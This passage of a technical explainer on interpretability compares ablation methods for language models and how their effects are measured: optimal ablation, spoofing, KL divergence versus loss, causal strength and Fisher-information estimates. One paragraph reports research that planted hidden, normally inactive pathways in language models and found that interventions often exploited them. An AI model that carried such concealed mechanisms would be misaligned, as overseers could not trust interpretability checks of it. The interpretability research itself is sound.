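The middle step requires $R$ to be independent of $x$. The inner average is then over the same distribution of inputs for every value of $R$, so it equals the gap for that constant. The last step holds because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input. The result is also only an average over inputs, so another constant may do less harm on some of them.

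Therefore, if a total ablation's $\Delta$ exceeds $\Delta(r^*)$, the excess is due to spoofing, though some spoofing can remain at $r^*$. If a component normally identifies the input exactly, every value it can take may point to a particular input, leaving no neutral value. The gap also doesn't capture losses that later components make up for, an effect called self-repair.

There is no formula for $r^*$, so Li and Janson search for it with stochastic gradient descent. They start with the constant at the feature's mean over the task's prompts. For each batch of prompts, they run the model with the constant in place of the feature, then use the gradient of the loss to adjust the constant to lower the loss. The model's weights never change. The constant settles after many batches, but it may be short of the true minimum, in which case the measured gap overstates the feature's importance.

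### Results on GPT-2 and the MIB benchmark

Li and Janson applied six kinds of ablation to each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The table includes five of the six kinds. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranks the components in the same order as counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Mean gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
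|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing made up about 89% of the zero-ablation gap, 82% of the resample gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap, so reading these gaps as measures of lost information would lead to large errors. The correlation of 0.907 is weaker evidence. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because edited prompts can introduce little conflicting information, but it is a partial ablation and there is no special reason to think it is right. Counterfactual and optimal ablation also differ more than the median suggests. Averaged over all components, the counterfactual gap is more than eight times the optimal one, so the two methods must disagree widely about a few components.

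In the same paper, Li and Janson apply the method to circuits. They kept some of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections between components, ablated the rest and looked for the set that best preserved the output. With 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller than the hand-made circuit's, while under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had gaps 84–85% smaller. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had inflated the hand-made circuit's gap, which is plausible if the circuit does contain the important parts.

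For factual recall, Li and Janson used the larger GPT-2-XL and prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". An older method adds random noise to the subject's tokens, then restores the original values of a few layers at a time to see which layers restore the answer. Li and Janson replaced the subject with a fitted constant instead. With the constant, the best group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant thus concentrated the effect in fewer layers. Li and Janson also replaced the later attention layers with constants to measure how much of the final prediction the model could already make partway through. These predictions were closer to the model's final output than those of the tuned lens, a standard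 method that trains a linear map for this purpose.

Optimal ablation did less well in an outside test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used gradient-based estimates to find circuits with three of the replacement values. It scored each method by how much its circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. It also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. There, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from that circuit above one from outside it, so higher is better.

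| Replacement value | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Counterfactual ablation performed best in the first three comparisons, but Mueller and colleagues had also used it to evaluate every circuit, which they acknowledge gave it an advantage. They also simplified optimal ablation by fitting each component's constant separately beforehand, whereas Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit. Because of the running time, they fitted constants only for the smaller models. Optimal ablation compared more favorably on GPT-2 under a companion score that rewards circuits for performing the task well, where it scored 0.95, counterfactual ablation 1.20 and mean ablation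 0.29.

The known circuit offers the fairest comparison because scoring against it requires no ablation. Counterfactual ablation did slightly worse there than the other methods, and optimal ablation did no better than the plain mean. This result comes from a single small model, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that a smaller gap produces a better ranking.

### A constant fitted to an average

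The optimal constant minimises an average over one distribution of inputs, which limits what we can learn from it about any particular input. Suppose the first input in the two-input example now makes up 90% of the data. The best constant then makes the model output (0.892, 0.108), the weighted average of its two normal outputs. The divergence is 0.08 nats on the common input and 2.15 nats on the rare one.

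| Share of the common input | Effect on the common input | Effect on the rare input | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 2.15 | 0.29 |

The model relies completely on the component in both cases. Judged by the second row, the component matters 27 times as much on the rare input, but only because that input occurs less often. Comparing per-input effects therefore measures how unusual each input is as well as how the model handles it.

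For the same reason, the constant changes with the task. A head may have one optimal constant on sentences about names and another on arithmetic, so part of any difference between its gaps on the two tasks may come from the constants. Narrowing the distribution makes the problem worse. If the distribution contains only one input, the optimal constant is the feature's own value on that input, and the gap is zero for every feature. Measuring a per-input effect therefore always requires a wider distribution to supply the replacement value, and the researcher has to choose that distribution separately from the inputs being tested.

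Li and Janson concede that fitting also carries a risk, because a fitted constant may bring out a mechanism the model had not been using for the task and so make the component look less necessary than it is. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied a related danger. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, then trained interventions to switch the model's answer. On a pronoun task, with three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measures of how far the edited activations lay from normal ones did not reliably identify these cases. The comparison with optimal ablation is loose, because optimal ablation uses a constant that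 is chosen to preserve the model's answers and can't adapt to the input. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using similar pathways, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one demanding test on subject–verb agreement.

### How often the choice matters

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results when researchers ablate large sets of components. Li and Subramani compared them on circuits for six tasks in five models. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80–0.86 for circuits of neurons. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for a set of school maths problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation.

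*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) points to one reason for the agreement between zero and mean ablation. In five of the models tested, average activations were very close to zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same value and their effects correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation fell to 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero. Much of the literature on ablation, including Li and Janson's comparison, uses GPT-2, so the two methods may disagree more in that literature than they would in many newer models.

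The choice of replacement value can change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual ablation, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point with each method, so the neurons appeared specialised for language in all three cases.

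Claims about single components depend more on the replacement value. In 2026 an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives a latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The latent fires when a word appears for the second time in a short stretch of text. Using prompts with a repeated token, the researcher removed each head in the layer in turn and measured how much the latent's activation changed.

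| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 appears to drive the latent. With mean ablation, the largest change comes from ablating head 2, which increases the latent's activation, so no head appears to drive it. The researcher preferred the second result because a head never outputs exactly zero in normal use. But the mean came from the same test prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition similarly on all of them, its mean output contains that signal, and mean ablation would leave it in place, as with the French latent. Using a mean taken over ordinary text would help determine whether head 3 drives the latent. This case involves only one latent in one layer, but it shows that a finding about a single head can depend on the replacement value.

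### Is there one correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines what a researcher is testing. They re-tested several published circuits and found that small, reasonable-looking changes of method altered the scores considerably. They think such scores reflect the method as well as the circuit, and they do not recommend any single approach as correct. Mueller and colleagues agree that the edited prompt largely determines the task. If the edit replaces one of the names with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different ability from producing the right name.

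Li and Janson hold that the question of how well a model can possibly perform without a component has a unique answer. The proof supports this once the researcher has fixed the input distribution and the loss. Their view is compatible with the more general one that every sufficiently precise question has one correct ablation. For example, an engineer who plans to delete a head should use zero ablation, because deleting a head sets its output to zero. An engineer who can replace the head with a constant should use the optimal constant. A researcher who wants to know whether a head passes on the name "Mary" needs prompts that differ in the name.

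On this view, choosing an ablation means choosing which question to answer, which resolves much of the dispute. People can still disagree about how to interpret the harm an ablation does beyond the optimal gap. This extra harm is a measurement error if the claim is that the model loses certain information when a head is missing, even if the same ablation would answer a different question. It is part of the result if the claim is about what the model does when the head outputs nothing.

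Published studies are often vague about which comparison they mean. "This head matters for the task" could mean that the head's output matters compared with no output, with a typical output, or with the output it would have had if one word of the input were different. The claim can be true for one of these comparisons and false for the others.

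## What KL divergence adds

Researchers can measure an ablation's effect by the rise in loss on the actual next token or by the KL divergence from the model's original output. The two measures agree on average under one condition. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and an ablation with a large KL divergence can even lower the loss.

### How the two measures are related

Let $p_x$ be the model's original distribution over next tokens on input $x$, and $q_x$ its distribution after the ablation. If the next token turns out to be $y$, the loss rises by $\ln p_x(y) - \ln q_x(y)$, which is negative if the ablation made $y$ more likely. KL divergence is the average of this quantity over all tokens, weighted by the original probabilities $p_x(y)$, so it is the expected rise in loss on text sampled from the original model. In real text, the next token follows some other distribution, $\rho_x$. Replacing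 the weights $p_x(y)$ with $\rho_x(y)$ gives the expected rise in loss on real text, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{expected rise in loss} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q_x) = \sum_y \big[\rho_x(y) - p_x(y)\big] \ln\frac{p_x(y)}{q_x(y)}$$

The right-hand side is zero if the model's predictions are exactly right ($p_x = \rho_x$). It can also average to zero over a dataset if the model's errors are unrelated to which tokens the ablation makes less likely.

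Suppose an ablation changes the probabilities of two tokens from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2). The KL divergence is 0.105 nats whatever the true probabilities are, but the expected rise in loss depends on them.

| True probabilities | Expected rise in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.203 | 0.105 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| (0.707, 0.293) | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.092 | 0.105 |

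In the last row the ablation corrects an error in the model, and the KL divergence gives no sign of it.

Real models may be far from meeting the condition. Li and Janson observe that larger models have a loss more than 1 nat below GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must differ from the true distribution by more than 1 nat on average. One could use a larger model's predictions in place of $\rho_x$, but not when studying the largest model available.

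### Arguments for each measure

The main argument for KL divergence is that gains on some inputs can't cancel out losses on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* documents this problem in causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about how a network works. The method replaces the activations that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the model keeps its average loss. Some false hypotheses passed because the replacements improved predictions on some inputs and worsened them on others by the same amount. Checking the loss on each input would have exposed these cases. However, the loss on a token still doesn't change when an ablation only moves probability between two wrong answers.

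A feature with no net effect on the loss in one dataset may also matter in another. It might handle an exception that is rare in the test data, or implement a rule left over from memorised examples. A researcher who wants to predict how the model will behave on new data has reason to look for such features.

The argument for label loss is that some changes in the output aren't worth explaining. For example, ablating part of a randomly initialised network changes its output, even though the network has learned nothing. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that doesn't change its average loss. An account that leaves out the noise fully explains the model's performance but not its output. Someone who only wants to know why the model performs well can ignore the KL divergence caused by removing the noise.

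Li and Janson nevertheless prefer KL divergence, partly because a search for the circuit with the lowest loss can discard components that the model uses. A model may trade some accuracy on a narrow task for better performance elsewhere, and a subset of its components can then have a lower loss on that task than the whole model. No circuit can have a lower KL divergence than the full model, since the full model's divergence from itself is zero.

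They also point out that KL divergence needs much less data. A text provides only one next token for each context, so the rise in loss depends on which token happens to occur. KL divergence avoids this noise by using the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the example above, the rise in loss on a single token is either −0.29 or 0.69 nats. If the tokens follow the original probabilities, the standard deviation is 0.48, more than four times the average effect. The noise is even larger relative to small effects, because the standard deviation is then roughly the square root of twice the KL divergence. For an ablation with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats on every input, the standard deviation is about 0.045, and it would take about 200,000 tokens to get the standard error of the average rise in loss down to a tenth of the effect.

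When there is enough compute for both measures, reporting KL divergence and the rise in loss together is more useful than reporting only one. Both are needed to identify a feature that changes predictions without improving them on balance, because ablating it produces a large KL divergence but almost no rise in loss.

### Reversing the direction

With the original distribution first, the KL divergence is largest when an ablation gives nearly zero probability to a token that was likely under the original model. If the ablated distribution comes first instead, the divergence is largest when the ablation raises a token's probability from nearly zero to a high value, so the choice can change which of two features ranks as more important.

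| What the ablation does | Original output | Ablated output | KL, original first | KL, ablated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly eliminates an option | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Introduces an option | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The two directions of KL divergence give almost the same value for very small changes because their second-order expansions are identical. Only KL(original ‖ ablated) equals the expected rise in loss when the original model's predicted probabilities are correct.

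### Cutting an arrow in a causal graph

Averaging KL divergences over inputs also has a basis in the theory of causality. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure of how strongly one variable influences another in a causal graph, where each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. It treats the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ as a wire and measures the effect of cutting it.

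The open end at $Y$ still needs an input. Janzing and colleagues feed it random values from the marginal distribution of $X$, which is the distribution of $X$ over the whole population, ignoring all other variables. They imagine an attacker who cuts the wire and wants to hide it. The attacker can see only the signal on that wire, so the best available disguise is a random signal with the same overall frequencies. If $Z$ stands for the other causes of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ after the cut is

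$$P_{\text{cut}}(y \mid z) = \sum_{x'} P(x')\, P(y \mid x', z)$$

The causal strength of the arrow is the KL divergence from the original joint distribution of all the variables to the joint distribution after the cut. Each joint distribution is a product of one factor per variable, and the cut changes only the factor for $Y$. All the other factors cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm, which leaves

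$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,z} P(x,z)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x,z) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{cut}}(Y \mid z)\big)$$

Causal strength is an average of KL divergences, one for each context $(x, z)$, weighted by how often the context occurs. In an example from the paper, $X$ is whether a person chooses to be vaccinated, $Z$ is the person's age and $Y$ is whether the person becomes infected. Cutting the arrow amounts to handing out the same number of vaccines at random. The term for a vaccinated 80-year-old compares that person's risk of infection with the average risk for 80-year-olds when vaccines are handed out at random.

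When the original distribution comes first in the KL divergence, each context is weighted by its original frequency. Janzing and colleagues note that reversing the order would weight contexts by their frequencies after the cut. When a researcher cuts several arrows at once, cuts elsewhere in the graph can change these frequencies, so the total would no longer split into a separate, local contribution for each affected variable.

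Janzing and colleagues' procedure is close to resample ablation, but it averages the outputs over the replacement values before taking the KL divergence, whereas resample ablation takes the KL divergence for each replacement and then averages. Because KL divergence is convex in its second argument, averaging the outputs first never gives a larger result. In the earlier example with outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the averaged output is (0.5, 0.5) and the causal strength is 0.64 nats, compared with 2.25 nats for resample ablation. Averaging the outputs thus removes the divergence added by spoofing in this example, although no single run outputs (0.5, 0.5).

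Averaging the KL divergences over contexts also prevents opposite effects in different contexts from canceling. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Setting $X$ to 1 instead of 0 leaves the overall probability that $Y$ is 1 at one half, so the average causal effect is zero. For any fixed $Z$, however, $X$ determines $Y$. Every context contributes $\ln 2$, so the causal strength is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

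### Information about particular inputs

If $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, causal strength equals their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is also an average, and its terms can differ enormously. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of inputs, and the model always outputs one token when it fires and another when it doesn't. After the cut, the model outputs the first token with probability 0.01 on every input.

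| Latent | Share of inputs | KL divergence on each input | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1% | 4.61 nats | 0.046 nats |
| Inactive | 99% | 0.010 nats | 0.010 nats |

The mutual information is 0.056 nats, so the average alone would suggest that the latent is minor. The 4.61 nats equal $-\ln 0.01$, so they partly reflect how rare the active inputs are, as with the optimal constant.

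Janzing and colleagues considered using channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of $X$ could produce. In this example it is 0.69 nats, however rarely the latent fires. They chose mutual information because it describes the influence $X$ has in practice rather than the influence it could have. Capacity also depends on values that rarely or never occur, which makes it hard to estimate from limited data.

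The individual terms are useful when influence is confined to a few situations. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error to move an object. A robot arm can move the object only when it is close enough, and early in training it rarely is. For each state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings, they compute

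$$C(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S' \mid s, a) \,\big\|\, P(S' \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $a$ is the robot's action and $S'$ is the object's next state. This is the mutual information between action and outcome in that one state. Seitzer and colleagues prove that its average over states is the causal strength defined by Janzing and colleagues, provided the choice of action does not depend on the state. They meet this condition by using uniformly random actions in the calculation.

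They then tested whether $C(s)$ could identify the states in which the robot could influence the object. On a task of picking up and placing an object, its average precision (maximum 1) was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for a simpler rule based on physical contact. The answers treated as correct were approximate, because they came from an estimate of how far the arm could reach. In a second dataset, recorded while the robot acted at random, the robot had influence in only 3.3% of the steps, so an average over all of them would give little information about when it has control.

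$C(s)$ still averages over actions. If the arm is beside the object but moves away, the state counts as one where the arm can influence the object, because another action would have moved it. The corresponding measure for an ablation would group inputs by context and average over the feature's values within each group. This measure is a conditional effect, which is less specific than the KL divergence on a single input.

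### Splitting KL divergence into information and shift

An ablation's average KL divergence splits into two parts with different meanings. The simplest case is an ablation after which the model's output $q$ is the same for every input, because the output depended on the input only through the ablated feature. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the original outputs $p_x$. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar p$ inside the logarithm gives

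$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_x(y) \ln \frac{p_x(y)}{\bar p(y)} + \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_x(y) \ln \frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The logarithm in the last term does not depend on $x$, so averaging over inputs simply turns $p_x(y)$ into $\bar p(y)$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big]}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{shift}}$$

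The information term is the mutual information between the input and a token sampled from the model's original output. The shift term measures how far the ablation moves the average output.

Suppose two equally common inputs have original outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the ablated output is (0.7, 0.3) on both. The average original output is (0.5, 0.5).

| Input | KL divergence | Information | Shift |
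|---|---|---|---|
| Original output (0.9, 0.1) | 0.116 | 0.368 | −0.252 |
| Original output (0.1, 0.9) | 0.794 | 0.368 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.087 |

The ablated model no longer distinguishes the inputs, which adds 0.368 nats. Its output also leans toward the first token without justification, which adds another 0.087 nats on average. On the first input, this lean favours the right token, so the shift is negative there, although its average over the inputs can never be negative.

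The average KL divergence is smallest when the shift is zero, which happens when $q = \bar p$. This is why the optimal constant in the earlier two-input examples made the model output the average of its normal outputs.

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence gives a similar identity, but neither term is the mutual information. The constant output that minimises the average divergence is then the normalised geometric mean of the original outputs. In this example, that is also (0.5, 0.5), but the average divergence becomes 0.593 nats. Of this, 0.511 is the minimum for any constant output, and 0.082 comes from the ablated output's difference from (0.5, 0.5).

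### When some of the context remains

Most ablations leave the model with plenty of other information about the input. Let $c$ be the retained context, meaning all the activations that the ablation leaves unchanged and on which the ablated output depends. The ablated output $q_c$ is then the same for all inputs with the same context. Let $\bar p_c$ be the average original output on those inputs. Applying the identity within each context and averaging over contexts gives

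$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q_c)\big] = I(X; Y \mid C) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_c \,\|\, q_c)\big]$$

The first term is the conditional mutual information between the input $X$ and the sampled token $Y$. It measures the information that reached the output through the ablated feature and was not available from the retained context. Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength splits in the same way, and show that the second term is zero if $X$ is independent of the other causes of $Y$.

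For example, suppose there are two equally common contexts, each with two equally common inputs.

| Context | Original outputs | Ablated output | KL divergence | Information | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.087 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0 | 0.226 |
| Average | | | 0.341 | 0.184 | 0.157 |

The information term and the shift term correspond only partly to deletion and spoofing. The information term is the least that deletion can add to the loss, since no output based only on the retained context could avoid it. Even the gap under optimal ablation can't be smaller than this term. Any effect of spoofing falls in the shift term, but that term can include other effects too. For example, the later layers might respond badly to the absence of a feature even if the replacement value contains nothing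 misleading.

In context 2, if the feature has different values on the two inputs and both lead to (0.9, 0.1), the difference doesn't affect the output, so the replacement must have caused the harm by being unlike either value. But the feature might instead have the same value on both inputs because the context determines it. Later layers may then depend on that value to produce the right output, and removing it would do damage even though it could be worked out from the context.

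### When the context determines the feature

Janzing and colleagues give an extreme example. As before, $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $Z$ is 1, but now $X$ is always a copy of $Z$, so $Y$ is always 0. Once $Z$ is known, $X$ gives no further information about $Y$, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But cutting the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ replaces the copy with an independent coin toss, which makes $Y$ random. The causal strength is 0.69 nats, and all of it comes from the shift term.

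Conditional information can also be zero when cutting an arrow has no effect. If three variables are copies of the same bit and $Y$ is their majority value, cutting the arrow from any one of them to $Y$ leaves $Y$ unchanged. The conditional information is zero in both examples, so it can't distinguish a feature that the output depends on from one that is redundant.

Neural networks usually resemble these examples more than ones with independent causes, because a feature is a fixed function of activations in earlier layers, and the ablation leaves those activations intact. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries much of their content past the ablated feature to later layers. The information term is then zero or close to it, and the shift accounts for almost all of the KL divergence.

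In the two-input example with outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), ablating the only component that identified the input gave a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. Suppose instead that an unablated component also identifies the input, but later layers cannot use that component to tell the inputs apart. The ablated output is still (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence is still 0.64 nats. The information term is now zero because the retained activations still identify the input, and the ablation has not introduced anything misleading. The divergence comes from removing a usable route from the information to the output.

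If removing a latent produces a KL divergence of 0.3 nats, the prediction changed by that much, but the latent didn't necessarily hold 0.3 nats of information that was missing from the rest of the network.

### Which kinds of removal measure information

The same difficulty arises when researchers remove parts of a model's input, such as a patient's age or a patch of an image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 such methods. Most models need a value for every input feature, so each method needs a rule for making a prediction when one is missing.

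Covert and colleagues ask which rules give predictions that obey the laws of probability. If $x_S$ stands for the features that remain and $x_R$ for those removed, the law of total probability requires

$$P(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_R} P(x_R \mid x_S)\, P(y \mid x_S, x_R)$$

The model supplies the last factor, so the only rule consistent with a given distribution of inputs is to average the model's outputs over possible values of the missing features, weighting each value by its probability given the remaining features. In the notation above, $q_c$ then equals $\bar p_c$, so the shift term is zero and the average KL divergence equals the conditional mutual information.

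Covert and colleagues show that several common rules approximate this one, or match it for a different distribution of inputs.

| Replacement for the removed feature | When the rule is consistent with the laws of probability |
|---|---|
| Values drawn given the remaining features, with outputs averaged | Always |
| Values drawn from the marginal distribution, with outputs averaged | If the features are independent |
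| The mean, as an approximation to the first rule | If the features are independent and the model is linear |
| Zero or another fixed value | For data in which the feature always has that value |

Blurring part of an image fails to qualify as removal at all, because the blurred image still depends on the original pixels.

With the first rule, KL divergence from the model's original output has an information-theoretic meaning even if the model is inaccurate. Label loss has one only if the model's predictions are optimal, which is also when the two measures agree. In that case, the rise in loss from removing all the features on a single input is the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more likely the features make the correct label. It is negative when the features make the correct label less likely. Its average over inputs is the mutual information between the features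 and the label, which can't be negative.

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can make features appear important even if the model never uses them. For example, a model might use blood pressure but not age. If a method removes both and then restores age, the prediction improves because age helps to predict blood pressure. Covert and colleagues suggest other ways of removing features for researchers who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

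The rule can fail in the opposite way for features inside a network. If the retained activations determine the ablated feature, the rule replaces the feature's value with the same value, so the output doesn't change and the feature appears to have no effect. To find out whether later layers use the feature, a researcher has to give it a value inconsistent with the retained activations.

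## Fisher information and gradient estimates

Ablating features one at a time takes an extra run of the model for each feature on each input. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing all of them on 1,000 prompts takes about a million runs. To avoid this many runs, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The usual first-order estimate works for the loss and the logit difference, but it is always zero for KL divergence. Estimating KL divergence therefore takes a second-order calculation, which uses the Fisher information of the model's output.

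### Attribution patching

The attribution $-fg$, used earlier for latents, extends to any change $d$ in an activation vector $h$. The estimate is the dot product of $d$ with the gradient $\nabla_h m$, which lists the rates at which the output measure $m$ changes with each entry of $h$:

$$\hat e(x) = \nabla_h m(x) \cdot d$$

Zero-ablating a latent with activation $f$ and direction $v$ is the case $d = -fv$. Attribution patching calculates this estimate for every component of interest. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the activations, and each component then needs only a dot product. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) scored all the components on a prompt in 0.8 seconds on Pythia-410M.

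The estimate goes wrong when the rates change between the original activation and its replacement. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 small whose effect on the task with John and Mary was the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

### Why the estimate is zero for KL divergence

The KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs is never negative, and it is zero when nothing is ablated. The unablated activation is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero. For this reason, any first-order attribution of a change in the whole distribution must be zero, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes*, a study of which input tokens influence a prediction. Attribution patching with this measure would therefore give every feature an importance of zero.

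To find the first term that isn't zero, let $u_i$ be the change in the logit of token $i$. The ablated probabilities are then $q_i = p_i e^{u_i} / \sum_j p_j e^{u_j}$. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{u_i} - \sum_i p_i u_i$$

For small changes, $e^{u}$ is about $1 + u + u^2/2$ and $\ln(1 + s)$ is about $s - s^2/2$. The terms in $u$ cancel, and what remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability:

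$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac12 \Big[\sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of probabilities, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the variance unchanged, as it should, because the softmax probabilities don't change either.

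An ablation changes an internal activation and affects the logits only through the later layers. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of $h$, so $u$ is approximately $Jd$. Substituting this gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

In *FishBack*, a method for steering a model by editing its activations, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the Fisher information of the output back to an earlier layer. Their $J$ stops at the last hidden state, and they include the unembedding matrix $W$ in the Fisher matrix as $W^\top F W$, but $G$ is the same.

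The logits are not a linear function of $d$, so $u$ also contains terms of order $d^2$. These don't affect the approximation, because the terms in the KL divergence that are linear in $u$ cancel. The network's curvature first affects the KL divergence at third order. As Liu and colleagues note, $G$ is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the unablated input.

The KL divergence is also directly related to attribution patching. We can compute a feature's attribution to the loss once for each possible next token, treating that token as the correct one. The average of these attributions, weighted by the model's probabilities, is zero, which is why the first-order estimate of the KL divergence is zero. The weighted average of their squares is $d^\top G d$, so the KL divergence is about half the mean squared attribution.

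### Two possible tokens

With only two tokens, only the change $\Delta$ in the difference between their logits matters, and the approximation reduces to $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The exact value can depend on which token gains probability.

| Original probability of the first token | Change in logit difference | Predicted KL | Exact KL if the first token gains | Exact KL if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
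| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.389 |

A logit change of 0.4 produces a KL divergence about 25 times as large when the model is undecided as when it is 99% certain. A feature can therefore matter far more in one context than in the other, even if it is equally active in both and has the same effect on the logits.

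The prediction is accurate for the small change but poor for the large one, where it can be too high or too low. When no token is clearly the most likely, the probabilities level off as they approach 0 and 1, so the true divergence is smaller than predicted. When the most likely token starts at a probability of 0.99 and the ablation lowers it to 0.64, the output enters a range where it is much more sensitive, and the true divergence is five times the prediction.

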